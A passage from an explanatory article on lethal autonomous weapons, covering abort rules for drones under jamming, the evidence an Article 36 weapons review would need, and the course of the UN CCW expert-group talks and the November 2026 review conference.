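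A cruder rule would suspend the attack whenever a person comes into view. This might work for a drone that hunts tanks, if it can detect people well enough. But in Venkat and Anjali's flight test, the best set-up usually missed a motionless person in dull clothes. The enemy could also exploit the rule by keeping someone near each tank. The rule is useless for a weapon that targets people, since every target would trigger it.

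The warning would therefore usually have to come from outside, such as from a patrol, a second drone, an aid organisation or the operator, and reach the weapon in time. Jamming can break the link to the weapon, as it often does in Ukraine. An army could program its drones to stop whenever they lose the link. That would protect the refugees, but it would make the drones useless in the places where the army most wants autonomy. Without such a rule, a drone that has lost its link keeps relying on the 05:30 reconnaissance. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military, but a commander who can't reach the drone cannot do so.

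The comparison with cars also fails in two other ways. A car can usually stop safely at the roadside, whereas an armed drone has to fly home, land or destroy itself. An enemy also has good reason to use camouflage, decoys or jamming to push a weapon outside the conditions it was designed for, while other drivers rarely try to confuse a self-driving car.

### What a weapons review would need to see

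Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to examine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. If a weapon is lawful only in certain settings, an average accuracy score is of little use to the reviewers. They would need evidence on at least these points:

- The permitted conditions, in terms that somebody can check. "Low risk to civilians" is too vague, while "within this boundary, for 45 minutes, after a search no more than 30 minutes old" can be checked.
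- Recall and false-alarm rates for each main condition, with the number of independent trials. The tests should include the civilian objects most likely to cause confusion, such as tractors for an anti-tank weapon.
- Performance just outside the permitted conditions. Shaya's radar networks lost much of their accuracy when the angle changed by only 15 degrees, so a small departure can matter a great deal.
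- How often, and how quickly, the weapon or its operators notice that conditions have changed. Testers could send actors into the area without warning the operators.
- Whether the weapon stops when told to, and what it does without a link. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the stop command fails less than once in 100 attempts, testers need 299 attempts without a failure.

Even good results on all these points would support approval only for the conditions tested. They also could not show whether a real valley is empty on a given morning, which the commander remains responsible for determining.

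Frequent updates, like those Ukrainian companies make to keep up with camouflage, complicate reviews because each new version may make different mistakes. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), proposed that states review any change that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. Repeating all the tests for every update could take longer than the update remains useful.

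Reviewers also can't test every combination of sensors and weapons in a network beforehand. Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that one sensor may find a target, another confirm it and a third component strike it, in combinations that change with the circumstances. A weapon that passed review with one drone's camera might later receive its targets from a satellite. The US Air Force program failed after changes that included a new sensor and viewing angle.

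### The UN talks at the end of 2026

Governments discuss these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the treaty's expert group already supported limiting the setting in its 2023 report, which concluded that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations. The report set no numerical limits and created no legal duty.

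The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 was more specific, proposing that states limit target types, duration, geographical scope and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. It would also have confined weapons to a defined perimeter and restricted their use to "military objects". Read literally, that phrase would exclude soldiers as targets, although the draft's explicit ban covered only attacks on civilians and civilian objects. None of this was final until the group agreed on everything.

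On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a final report by consensus, with elements for a possible instrument. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained that a weapon still counts if people give it a class of targets and it chooses among them. The drone in the valley would therefore count, but a drone that people had sent against a particular formation they had identified themselves might not.

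The December wording is an unreliable guide to what states agreed in September. At a meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had been deleted. The chair said the agreed elements included a requirement for human control and judgement, along with measures for exercising it. Türkiye said these references set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. It also said it would conduct weapons reviews only according to its own obligations, as it is not a party to Additional Protocol I. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of control.

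Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the September text a sufficient basis for negotiating a new treaty. Members of the existing treaty met in November to decide whether to negotiate one. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked a mandate to do so. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough.

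The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The general law of war still applies to these weapons, but it does not specify how small an area or how short a flight must be.
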